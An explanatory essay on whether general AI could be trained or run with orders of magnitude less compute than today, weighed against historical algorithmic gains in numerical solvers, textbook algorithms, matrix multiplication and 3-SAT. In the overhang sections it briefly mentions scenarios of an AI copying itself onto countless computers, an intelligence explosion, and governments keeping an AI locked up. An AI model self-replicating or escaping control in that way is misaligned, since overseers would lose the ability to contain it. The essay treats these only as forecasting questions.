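# What algorithmic progress in other computing fields suggests about a compute overhang for AI

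## The claim that general AI needs far less compute than is used today

A better algorithm can reach the same result with less calculation, sometimes thousands of times less. Some researchers think that, with the right algorithm, general AI (AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do, also called AGI) could run on a small fraction of the computing power used for today's largest systems. Some of them think it could be trained on a small fraction too. If they are right, the world already has enough hardware for general AI many times over and lacks only the algorithm. This low-compute view affects how suddenly we should expect general AI might arrive and who could build it. Nobody can test the view directly until the algorithm exists, but researchers can use decades of results from older fields of computing, such as chess, optimisation and logic solving, to work out how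 much algorithms improved there and in what steps.

### Compute, training and running

Compute is the amount of calculation that a task uses. The usual unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A machine's speed is the number of these it can do per second, written FLOP/s. Because these quantities vary so much, people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A difference of four orders of magnitude is a factor of 10,000.

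An AI system uses compute when it is trained and again each time it runs. In training, a computer works through a large body of examples and adjusts the system's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its responses. Running the system means using it once it is trained. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Running it takes roughly two operations per parameter for each word fragment it produces, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP, about a trillionth of the training compute. Because a system can need far less compute to run than to train, evidence that general AI would run on a small machine is not enough to show that anyone could train it on one.

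The algorithmic gain is the factor by which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result. For example, someone looking for a name in an alphabetical list of a million names may have to check every entry if they read from the top. If they instead open the list in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat this with what remains, they need about 20 checks, a gain of a factor of 50,000. On a list of a thousand names, the same method gains only a factor of 100. A gain that grows with the size of the task in this way is scale-dependent. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the algorithmic gain since a chosen starting year. If a laboratory's physical compute has grown tenfold and its algorithms have become three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown thirtyfold.

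### Two meanings of compute overhang

The low-compute view matters most for the debate about takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI would go from near human level to far beyond it. The fast extreme is a "hard takeoff", which the essay *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* describes as a rise from the capability of a single human to that of human civilisation in days or hours. One possible cause of a fast takeoff is a compute overhang, a term writers use for two different situations.

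In the first situation, enough hardware exists before anyone has found the right algorithm. An entry on the forum LessWrong describes a computing overhang as a situation in which general AI becomes possible on a small fraction of the easily available hardware, so that people (or the AI itself) can copy it onto countless computers, or an intelligence explosion follows. In the second situation, the overhang appears after the first general AI is built. Suppose that AI is so inefficient that it barely runs on the world's largest cluster, leaving no spare hardware. If researchers or the AI itself then find a way to do the same work with a thousandth of the compute, the same cluster can run a thousand copies. The overhang here is the difference in compute between the first working design and the more efficient designs that could be reached from it.

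The difference between the two senses matters in arguments about policy. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Steven Byrnes (2023), a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as favouring an early arrival of general AI partly because it would bring "a slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang". Altman is using the first sense. Chips accumulate each year, so an algorithm that arrives later could run on more of them. Byrnes thinks this argument is weak because he estimates that existing hardware is already sufficient, so hurrying can no longer prevent the overhang. Altman's side could fairly reply that waiting would still enlarge it.

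People disagree about whether the first general AI will use compute inefficiently. Byrnes considers the objection that early versions will be so inefficient that only the biggest clusters can run them. He replies that people do far more experiments on small clusters than on giant ones, so a start-up or university group might well find the new algorithm first and bring it to human level with the machines it already has. A commenter on his later essay, Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer, somebody will use an immature version of the same method on a much bigger cluster to automate large parts of AI research. If the commenter is right, the new method will arrive while it still needs a large cluster, and the remaining overhang will be of the second kind.

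### Why the size of the jumps matters

Let H be the compute that the best-equipped project can obtain, and R the compute that general AI requires under the best algorithm known at the time. General AI becomes possible when H/R reaches 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each year H doubles and algorithms become three times as efficient, so that H/R grows sixfold. The project would have enough compute for one system when general AI first becomes possible, six systems a year later, and a thousand after nearly four years.

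Now suppose the algorithmic progress comes all at once. A project has a tenth of the compute it needs, and somebody finds an algorithm that divides the requirement by 10,000, so H/R rises from 0.1 to 1,000. In general, if a single advance multiplies H/R by J and takes a project past the threshold of 1, the new ratio is between 1 and J, because the old ratio was below 1.

Small gains leave no such surplus because developers soon use each saving for larger systems, cheaper service or more experiments, and the rest of the world has time to react to what they build. A large jump can suddenly free up the hardware that years of investment have accumulated for other purposes, and there is a lot of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimated that the five AI developers with the most resources probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of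 one year. Google and Meta together owned about a third of the total, but much of theirs served cloud customers and recommender systems. Running a new algorithm on such chips would require outbidding their current users, stealing access or waiting, but the chips would not have to be manufactured first.

A field can improve by a factor of 10,000 through a single discovery or through about thirteen successive doublings. Progress is lumpy when a few large jumps supply most of the total gain. Assessing a possible overhang therefore requires knowing how lumpy a field's progress was, as well as its total gain.

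### The low-compute view in its holders' numbers

The boldest figures come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-time writer on the dangers of AI. In Ngo and Yudkowsky (2021), a written conversation, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how much improvement people could get out of existing hardware in about a decade by working on algorithms alone. He pointed to an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold gain over seven years. Yudkowsky replied that a superintelligence could probably do human-equivalent thinking at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. He would not be surprised if the best that people could ever achieve was general AI running on a 1995 home computer, but he did not know whether getting fairly close to that limit would take a hundred years or a thousand.

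A home processor of 1995 ran at around 100 million cycles per second, so the remark implies that general AI could eventually run on something near 10⁸ FLOP/s. But that end point is perhaps centuries away, and Ngo had asked about a decade. The remark also covers only running an AI, not training one. Byrnes, who shares the general outlook, found no written justification for the numbers. He passes on an objection to the 286, that doing even a few operations on every pixel of a video feed would exceed the chip's speed. He adds that the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, which he suspects is too little to hold the knowledge needed for a world this complicated. Home computers of 1995 typically had no more working memory than that, so his doubt about memory applies to them too.

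Yudkowsky's nearer-term position is more useful for a comparison with other fields. When Ngo asked what, if anything, his view implied about the future of the 44-fold trend, Yudkowsky answered that making a fixed algorithm more efficient often matters little beside "switching to different algorithms doing different things". He granted that governments in control of all the specialised chips could keep a general AI locked up through seven years of such gains if nobody was tempted to make it more powerful and its dangerous settings were clearly marked and known to everyone. Even then, he worried about a shift as large as the start of deep learning, which he dated to 2006. After such a shift, governments would have to control individual GPUs. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip for video games that does many calculations at once, and chips of this type now do most AI work.) Ngo did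 not expect another such shift, in part because he was not sure that the first had been one. Neural networks, the systems of adjustable parameters used in deep learning, seemed to him to have improved fairly continuously over many decades.

In January 2023, Byrnes gave a 75% probability that a single high-end gaming PC of the time, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, would be enough to run a general AI at human speed. He gave 85% to the weaker claim that a gaming PC on sale in 2033 would run one at a fifth of human speed or better. To qualify, the system must be as good at innovative science as the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate refers to the state of the art three years after the method becomes widely known, when people have had time to make it more efficient, so the first version could need much more compute.

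Byrnes based the probabilities on a comparison with the brain, from which he estimated that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s is a very conservative upper bound on the compute needed to run general AI. An RTX 4090 graphics card performs 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. In June 2024 he conceded that he had underestimated how much information a human brain may store, and raised his memory limit from 10 to 100 gigabytes, which is more than the card holds. He kept the probabilities the same because he thought his other guesses left enough slack. He thinks that if he is wrong by three orders of magnitude or more, the most likely reason is that researchers will miss some principle that lets the brain run on so little compute, make up for it with scale, and still not have found it a few years later.

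The 2023 essay mentions training only as a side note. Byrnes observes that raising a newborn into a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the compute that the engineer's brain then uses in a year of work. If general AI kept the same proportion, training would take as much compute as running the system for 20 years, or about 6 × 10²² FLOP at his upper bound. By 2025 he had made low training compute a main claim. He guessed that human-level AI would need something like one consumer gaming GPU, "even for training from scratch", and a thousandth of the training compute that developers used for language models in 2022. His reference point is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the guess comes to 2 × 10²² FLOP. He adds that training on a single consumer card might take many months, and that he expects researchers to use ten or so H100s, Nvidia's data-centre chips, for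 perhaps a couple of weeks. An H100 does around 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at the precision usual in training, so ten of them would do about 10²² FLOP in two weeks, which is roughly consistent with the thousandfold reduction.

Byrnes thinks language models will never reach general AI at any scale. He expects it to come from a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the brain's, to which the present relation between compute and performance would not apply. Once that algorithm was known, he thinks, tens of thousands of groups around the world could train such a system. He and Yudkowsky both expect the saving to come from replacing the current algorithm, not from language models needing less compute, and both consider the current algorithm's trend lines poor evidence of how large the saving would be.

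### The contrary estimates

Other people's estimates of the compute needed to run general AI are about three orders of magnitude higher. Byrnes reports that 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for human-level AI five years after its first demonstration. He calls this too high by at least three and a half orders of magnitude. In one respect the disagreement is wider than the difference in numbers, because Metaculus asked about a much lower level of ability than von Neumann's. But Byrnes suggests that a crude method could meet this lower standard by using a huge model, so the disagreement may be narrower in another respect.

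Technical readers of the essay objected to how it converted the brain's computation into graphics card performance. One accepted that the brain performs something like 10¹⁴ relevant events per second, but argued that the same work would take about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s on a GPU, because GPUs reach their advertised speed only on dense blocks of arithmetic and the brain's connections are sparse. The same commenter calculated that moving data in and out of memory would be a tighter limit than arithmetic, so a single brain-sized model would need a hundred RTX 4090s. That many cards would be inconvenient for a hobbyist, but a company could easily afford them, so even with this correction there would be an overhang in running.

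Estimates of training compute vary much more. In their 2021 conversation, Yudkowsky described, in order to reject it, a calculation in the style of a report from the funder Open Philanthropy. It multiplied 10¹⁶ operations per training step by 10¹³ steps, for a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, to get 10²⁹ FLOP. Changing one assumption in Byrnes's own estimate of the compute needed to run an AI gives a similar figure for training. Byrnes assumes that training takes as much compute as 20 years of running, but he notes that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, put it at several hundred million years' worth, apparently by extrapolating from language models. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 300 million years of running takes about 10³⁰ FLOP. Someone can therefore accept everything Byrnes says about running an AI on a gaming PC and still conclude that only the largest organisations on Earth, or nobody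 yet, could train it. Byrnes admits that he has no great explanation for the gap between the two ratios.

| Estimate | Running compute (FLOP/s) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, limit of human ingenuity | about 10⁸ | none given |
| Byrnes, 2023 | at most 10¹⁴ | about 6 × 10²² |
| Byrnes, 2025 | one consumer GPU, about 10¹⁴ | about 2 × 10²² |
| Commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay | about 10¹⁷ | none given |
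| Metaculus median, early 2023 | 3 × 10¹⁷ | none given |
| Brain-based calculation that Yudkowsky rejects | none given | 10²⁹ |
| Byrnes's running figure with Karnofsky's ratio | 10¹⁴ | about 10³⁰ |

### How large a reduction the view requires

Comparing these claims with the history of other fields requires an estimate of the algorithmic gain they imply. A machine running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the brain's supposed speed, does about 3 × 10²¹ operations in a year, which is roughly the longest a small group would wait for one training run on one machine. In thirty years, the approximate length of a human upbringing and education, it does about 10²³. Both of Byrnes's training figures fall between these two totals.

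Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, has released data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Many took considerably less, and the totals include reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the very largest models having used more. So 10²⁶ FLOP is a round figure for a large training run in 2026, above the typical Claude model and possibly below the biggest.

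Cutting training compute from 10²⁶ to 10²³ would be a 1,000-fold reduction, and cutting it to 3 × 10²¹ would be a reduction of about 30,000-fold. For the low-compute view to hold for training, algorithms would therefore have to become three to four and a half orders of magnitude more efficient than they are today.

The estimated saving of three to four and a half orders of magnitude depends on its inputs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would miss some capable models and proposed 10²⁵, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Starting from a strong model of that smaller size reduces the required saving to between two and three and a half orders. A larger correction may be needed in the other direction, because the comparison assumes that today's methods would produce general AI at about 10²⁶ FLOP. If they would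 need 10²⁹, the new algorithm has to save six to seven and a half orders, and if they would never get there, as Byrnes believes, no finite ratio describes the improvement. The original estimate is therefore the saving relative to the compute used today, and a lower bound on the improvement over what today's methods would need. The choice of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s matters as much. With the Metaculus median instead, thirty years of running takes about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, somewhat more than a large training run in 2026, and the overhang in training disappears.

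The claimed reduction by a factor of 1,000 to 30,000 applies only to training, and the gap for running a model is smaller. A model the size of GPT-3 needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per word fragment, and an RTX 4090 can do arithmetic fast enough to produce over two hundred fragments a second. But the model's uncompressed parameters take up 700 gigabytes, and the card has only 24 gigabytes of memory. The claim that a gaming PC could run general AI is therefore mainly about how much ability fits into a model of modest size.

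The speed of algorithmic progress also matters. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) collects estimates that put the algorithmic gain for language models at roughly three- to fourfold a year, so the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. If these rates held, the compute needed would fall by three orders of magnitude in five to seven years and by four and a half in seven to ten. Training on a gaming PC could then become possible without a sudden jump, and developers would have used each saving as it came. The fear that hardware capacity will suddenly be freed up would be better supported by a precedent from a field that already had capable people working on it, in which one new algorithm cut the compute for a result they wanted by a factor of at least 1,000 within a year or two.

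## Evidence from theory: how the known algorithms for 113 problems improved

Textbook problems, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest route through a network, are the simplest place to look for such a precedent. Each is stated exactly and has a definite right answer, so a theorist can work out how many operations an algorithm needs without running it. Dividing the older algorithm's count by the newer one's then gives the algorithmic gain, with no hardware effect to remove.

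### Worst-case complexity and the size of the problem

The number of operations an algorithm performs depends on the size of its input, which theorists call n. The number may also vary between inputs of the same size, so theorists usually count the operations for the hardest one. That count, as a function of n, is the algorithm's worst-case complexity. Theorists simplify it by keeping only the fastest-growing term and dropping the constant in front. A sorting method that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps becomes O(n²), which means that on large inputs it never takes more than some fixed multiple of n² steps.

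An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of operations it needs grows like a power of the input size n, such as n² or n³, and in exponential time if each additional item multiplies that number, as in 2ⁿ. For n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. A machine doing 10¹⁸ operations per second would need about 40,000 years to perform 2¹⁰⁰ operations.

When a new algorithm lowers a problem's complexity, the gain grows with the size of the problem. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) illustrates this with nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a new one. The best algorithm improves on the first by a factor of 15 when there are a hundred stored items, and by a factor of about four million when there are a hundred million. Any claim that an algorithm became a thousand times better should therefore state the problem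 size.

### A worked example: the Poisson equation

The Poisson equation can be used to find the steady temperature at every point of a solid from the heat sources inside it. To solve it on a computer for a cube, engineers lay a grid of n × n × n points over the cube and compute the temperature at each point. Each point has one equation relating its temperature to those of its six neighbours, so n = 64 gives 262,144 equations with as many unknowns.

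The applied mathematician David Keyes listed four successive methods in his lecture slides, *Scientific Discovery through Advanced Computing* (2005). The last two columns below follow from his formulas, with logarithms to base 2.

| Year | Method | Operations | Operations at n = 64 | Gain over the previous method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Banded elimination | n⁷ | 4.4 × 10¹² | – |
| 1950 | Successive over-relaxation | n⁴ log n | 1.0 × 10⁸ | 44,000 |
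| 1971 | Conjugate gradients | n^3.5 log n | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 8 |
| 1984 | Full multigrid | n³ | 2.6 × 10⁵ | 48 |

Elimination, which schools teach for two or three equations, uses one equation to express one unknown in terms of the others, substitutes that expression into the remaining equations, and repeats. If we number the grid points row by row and layer by layer, a point's neighbours are at most n² places away in the numbering. Removing one unknown then changes up to n² equations with up to n² entries each, which takes about n⁴ operations. Removing all n³ unknowns therefore takes about n⁷ operations.

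Successive over-relaxation starts from a guess, then visits each point in turn and moves its temperature towards the value that would fit its neighbours, overshooting by a fixed proportion. One sweep over the grid takes about n³ operations, and with the right overshoot about n log n sweeps are enough. The method of conjugate gradients chooses each correction so that it does not undo earlier ones. Combined with a preliminary transformation of the equations, it reduces the number of sweeps to about √n log n.

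Multigrid removes the remaining inefficiency. A few local sweeps smooth out errors that jump from one point to the next, but an error that varies gently across the whole cube takes many sweeps to disappear, because each sweep updates a point using only its neighbours. Multigrid transfers this remaining error to a coarser grid with half as many points in each direction. The error changes more from point to point on the coarser grid, so a few sweeps reduce it, and each sweep takes an eighth of the work. Multigrid repeats this step on coarser and coarser grids. The total work is 1 + 1/8 + 1/64 + …, or 8/7, times the work on the finest grid, so it stays proportional to n³.

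The last method improves on the first by a factor of n⁴, or about 16 million at n = 64. Keyes notes that this would cut a six-month calculation to one second. He also points out that hardware improved by the same factor over the same period of about 36 years, assuming that chip performance doubled every 18 months (Moore's law).

Hardware improved steadily, while the algorithms improved in three steps. Within three years, the 1950 step supplied 4.6 of the algorithms' total gain of 7.2 orders of magnitude. The two later steps together gave a factor of 384 over 34 years, or about 19% a year, which was much slower than hardware improved.

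The step of 1950 supports the low-compute view less strongly than it first appears to. A change of method gave a factor of 44,000 in three years, but part of that factor comes from the choice of starting point. Relaxation without the overshoot is much older than computers, and Carl Friedrich Gauss described a version of it in the 1820s. It needs about n⁵ log n operations on this problem, so someone who already used it would have gained only a factor of n, or 64, from the overshoot.

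The factor of 44,000 also depends on the choice of n = 64. Computers of 1950 typically held around a thousand numbers in working memory, so nobody could have solved a problem with 262,144 unknowns by either method. On an 8 × 8 × 8 grid, with 512 unknowns, switching from elimination to over-relaxation reduces the work by a factor of about 170. The rest of the gain came gradually over the following decades, as machines grew large enough for finer grids.

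This second point can also support the low-compute view. When researchers find a scale-dependent gain early, while machines are small, users get its full value only gradually, as machines grow. If they had found over-relaxation only after machines could handle a grid with a thousand points on each side, it would have immediately cut the work of elimination by a factor of 100 million. AI developers already train at very large scale, so a new learning algorithm whose advantage grew with compute would deliver most of that advantage at once.

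### The record for 113 problems

In 2010, science advisers to the US president wrote that algorithmic gains had in many areas "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors, but they relied on one class of problem, linear solvers. A single example can show that such gains are possible but not how often they happen. Sherry and Thompson set out to measure what was typical. They identified eleven subfields of computer science from university syllabuses and took 57 textbooks, one per subfield for each decade since the 1960s where one existed. They listed the problems these books treated as important and grouped all the algorithms for each problem into a "family", which produced 113 families. They then searched more than 1,137 research papers for improvements to these algorithms.

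Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case complexity. By this standard, the average family had eight algorithms but only 1.44 improvements after the first. They describe the improvements as "large, but infrequent", in contrast to the smooth progress of hardware. This pattern is partly a product of their counting method, which excludes any refinement that leaves the complexity unchanged, even one that saves 90% of the work. A field could improve steadily through such refinements and still appear in their data as a flat line with one or two steps.

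Sherry and Thompson compared algorithm families by dividing the number of operations the first algorithm needs at a fixed n by the number the best one needs, then spreading the gain evenly over the years since the first. They measured hardware progress with the SPECInt benchmark of processor speed from 1978 to 2017. Their earlier draft, *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, puts the hardware gain since 1978 at 50,000-fold, or roughly 32% a year. The last column of the table is calculated from their medians.

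| Problem size (n) | Median gain per year | Families that beat hardware | Years to gain 1,000-fold at the median rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 6% | 18% | 119 |
| One million | 15% | 30% | 49 |
| One billion | 28% | 43% | 28 |

The median family outpaces hardware only when n reaches about a trillion. The results do not depend much on how the two researchers drew the boundaries between problems. In the earlier draft, they divided the same literature into 128 families and found the same three medians, with 17%, 30% and 45% of families outpacing hardware.

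The families varied widely around the median. Just under half improved little or not at all, even on large inputs. At the other extreme, 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, because a polynomial algorithm replaced an exponential one. These yearly rates are averages, and the improvement itself came in one or two sudden steps. One example is the problem of arranging a search tree so that the most frequent look-ups are the quickest. The obvious method, trying every possible tree, takes exponential time. In 1971 Donald Knuth found a polynomial method, and in the same year T. C. Hu and A. C. Tucker reduced the number of steps to about n log n, where it has remained.

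The maximum subarray problem improved almost as suddenly, though its algorithms were never exponential. The task is to find the run of consecutive numbers in a list that has the largest sum. When Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977, his first method added up every possible run, which takes about n³ steps. He soon reduced this to n², Michael Shamos reached n log n within two years, and Jay Kadane reached n in 1982. Kadane's algorithm reads the list once and records the best run ending at each number, which is either the number alone or the number added to the best run ending just before it. For a list of a million numbers, the three improvements cut the number of steps by factors of a million, 50,000 and 20. That is a total of twelve orders of magnitude in five years, and the complexity has not improved since.

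In this example the gains came while the problem was new. No laboratory had been running the n³ method on lists of a million numbers, which would have taken 10¹⁸ operations, so Kadane's discovery did not leave any large machines idle. The exponential families are an extreme case. Their first algorithms were useless for all but tiny inputs, and the better ones made new calculations possible without freeing hardware from old ones. Someone who holds the low-compute view could answer that general AI is in the same position, because if today's methods would never produce it at any scale, as Byrnes believes, the discovery he expects would also make something possible for the first time. But the hardware to run it would already be there, because people have bought it for other AI work.

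The chance of a large step in any given year was small. Sherry and Thompson calculate that between 1940 and 2019, an algorithm family in the n³ class had a 1.55% chance per year of moving to n², and one in the n² class had a 0.5% chance of moving to n. Either move is a millionfold gain when n is one million. At 1.55% a year, the chance of such a step in a decade is about 14%. These averages include new problems with crude first solutions, so they probably overstate the chance for a problem that many people have already worked on.

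Progress also slowed. In the 1970s, researchers started 23 new algorithm families and improved 34% of those already known, but both figures fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson offer several possible reasons: some algorithms had reached a proven optimum, the easier discoveries may have run out, and researchers may have turned to approximate methods. Only the first would mean that no further gains are possible.

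### Limits of the study

Theorists drop constant factors, which can make an algorithm look better than it is. If the constant rose sharply each time complexity fell, the gains would be overstated. Sherry and Thompson checked this by reconstructing the full number of steps for the first and last algorithms in 65% of the families, mostly from the original descriptions. Including the constants hardly changed the gains. In families that went from exponential to polynomial time, the constant fell by 28% on average. Sherry and Thompson warn that the other 35% of families may be different, because complicated algorithms tend to have large constants and steps that are hard to count.

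Matrix multiplication is the best-known exception. It matters directly for AI because most of the arithmetic in training a neural network consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. By repeatedly dividing large matrices into four blocks and applying this method, he reduced the growth to about n^2.81. Theorists had lowered the exponent to about 2.371 by 2024, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof, found by its AI, that any exponent above 9/4 is possible. Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, then constructed an explicit algorithm that reaches the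 same bound by repeatedly dividing matrices into blocks, as Strassen did.

For matrices 10,000 numbers wide, n³ is 10¹² and n^2.25 is 10⁹. If the constants were equal, the new algorithm would cut the work a thousandfold, the smaller of the two reductions in training compute that the low-compute view requires. But the constants are far from equal, and the gain saves no compute in practice. Sherry and Thompson knew of no implementation of the record-holding algorithm of 1990 or its successors, whose constants are too large for practical use. Maier does not expect the exponent of 9/4 to change practical computing either.

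The study also leaves out gains that people do use. It covers only exact algorithms, which always return the right answer to a precisely stated problem. General AI is not a precisely stated problem, and training a neural network is a search for settings that work well enough. The study excludes savings in memory and methods that spread the same work over many processors, although parallel chips made much of modern AI possible. It also rates algorithms by their worst case, which puts Quicksort, one of the most widely used sorting methods, level with the crudest ones. Quicksort needs about n² steps on its worst inputs but only about n log n on a typical list.

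Sherry and Thompson also set the gain to zero when a faster exponential algorithm replaces a slower one, because both remain impractical at the sizes they consider. At smaller sizes the difference can be large. Subset Sum, for example, is the problem of deciding whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Trying every selection takes about 2ⁿ steps. A better method splits the numbers into two halves, lists the possible sums of each half, and looks for a matching pair, which takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. For 60 numbers, this reduces a billion billion steps to about a billion, but it would count as no improvement in their rates.

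### Floors that theorists have proved

Algorithms for some problems stop improving because no better one exists. Sorting by comparison is the standard example. A list of n different items can be in n! (n factorial) possible orders, and the algorithm must determine which. Each comparison has a yes-or-no answer, which in the worst case leaves at least half of the remaining orders possible, so any method needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons. For a million items this is about 18.5 million. Merge sort, which John von Neumann devised in the 1940s, never needs more than about 19 million, so later algorithms could reduce the worst-case number by at most 3%.

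The lower bound for the Poisson equation is simpler. The answer consists of n³ temperatures, and a computer has to write down each of them, so no method's running time can grow more slowly than n³. Multigrid already achieves this rate, so further improvements can only reduce the constant factor. *Ultrascalable Implicit Finite Element Analyses in Solid Mechanics* describes multigrid as theoretically optimal for the problem.

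Many theorists had expected the exponent for matrix multiplication to fall to 2. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it is exactly 9/4, so no later algorithm can have a lower exponent. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that an independent rebuild passed two separate checkers. The accompanying manuscript also shows that multiplying two n × n matrices takes at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions. For matrices 10,000 wide that is 5 × 10⁸, so no algorithm could reduce the ordinary method's multiplications by more than a factor of 2,000.

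A floor of this kind applies only to the problem as stated. A programmer who has to sort whole numbers from a small range can count how often each one occurs, which takes about 4n steps and no comparisons. Similarly, the matrix floor applies to computing an exact product of two arbitrary matrices, but a learning algorithm could use approximate products or a different kind of calculation. Nobody has proved a floor for general intelligence. The theorems mentioned here neither rule out the low-compute view nor support it.

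### Floors that theorists had assumed

For most hard problems, nobody knows how to prove a strong lower bound on the computation needed. Complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016) that his field relies on unproved assumptions instead. He acknowledged that nobody could be fully confident in the stronger assumptions, but he did not expect anyone to disprove them soon.

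Several of these assumptions concern 3-SAT, a basic problem of logic. It has n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions on three variables each, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". The task is to decide whether some choice of values meets all the conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. If this is true, better algorithms can lower the rate of exponential growth only down to some limit. A stronger version of the hypothesis says that, as the conditions are allowed to contain more variables, the number of steps the best possible algorithm needs gets closer to 2ⁿ.

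Both hypotheses are false. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm, found by its AI, that solves 3-SAT in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for every positive c once n is large enough. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a second refutation, found by an internal version of its model Claude. Both companies supplied proofs in Lean. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the exponent in OpenAI's result grows in proportion to n log log n / √(log n). This grows more slowly than n, so in theory the speedup over exhaustive search eventually exceeds any fixed factor.

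The exponent shrinks relative to n extremely slowly. If the constant hidden in the formula is 1 and logarithms are to base 2, then with 65,536 variables, log n is 16, and both log log n and the square root of log n are 4. The exponent therefore equals n, and the formula guarantees no improvement over trying every choice. Under the same assumptions, the exponent drops to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe.

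In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Stefan Szeider of TU Wien calculates from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the faster of the algorithm's two versions tries every possibility on all inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses (the individual conditions). No computer could store an input that long. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no modified version will ever beat the method at the core of today's practical solvers, though some readers hoped one might help with real problems.

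The refutation has a larger effect on what theorists can say about other problems. The hypothesis implied that no algorithm could find k people who all know each other in a network of n much faster than by checking every group of k. The stronger version implied that no algorithm could compute the edit distance between two texts, the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, in substantially fewer than n² steps. These conclusions may still be true, as Computational Complexity points out, but the hypotheses no longer support them. An n log n method for edit distance, which the stronger version would have ruled out, would be about 50,000 times faster than an n² one for two texts of a million characters.

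The new algorithm does not improve the best methods for other hard problems, such as Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of cities. Translating these problems into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the saving disappears. The result also does not settle whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to answer that question soon.

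Another of the assumptions that Fortnow listed in 2016, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be correct. It implies limits on how well fast algorithms can approximate certain answers, such as the smallest set of points that touches every link in a network. A simple method finds a set at most twice the smallest possible size, and the conjecture implies that no fast method can guarantee a ratio clearly below two unless P equals NP. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes a large OpenAI release that included a proof of the conjecture, also checked in Lean. AI produced this proof in the same month that it removed another assumed limit.

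That release contained solutions to 372 major open problems, including the upper bound of 9/4 for matrix multiplication. Fortnow wrote that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced further in a day than in the previous three decades. Sherry and Thompson's data end in 2019 and cover what people found without such help, so their yearly rates may be too low for future years. The 3-SAT and matrix results were among the most striking of the autumn, and each ended decades of slow or stalled progress in a single step, but neither has yet reduced the computation needed for any task on a real machine.

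## Old and new solvers run on the same machines: optimisation and logic

The most quoted figure for algorithmic progress comes from a single production planning model. *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers, attributes it to Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimisation. Solving the model would have taken 82 years with the computers and algorithms of 1988, but took about a minute by 2003. Of this 43 million-fold speedup, a factor of about 1,000 came from faster processors and about 43,000 from better algorithms. The algorithmic factor alone is larger than the entire reduction in training compute that the low-compute view requires, and the problem was a practical one that companies would pay to solve.

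### The 82-year model

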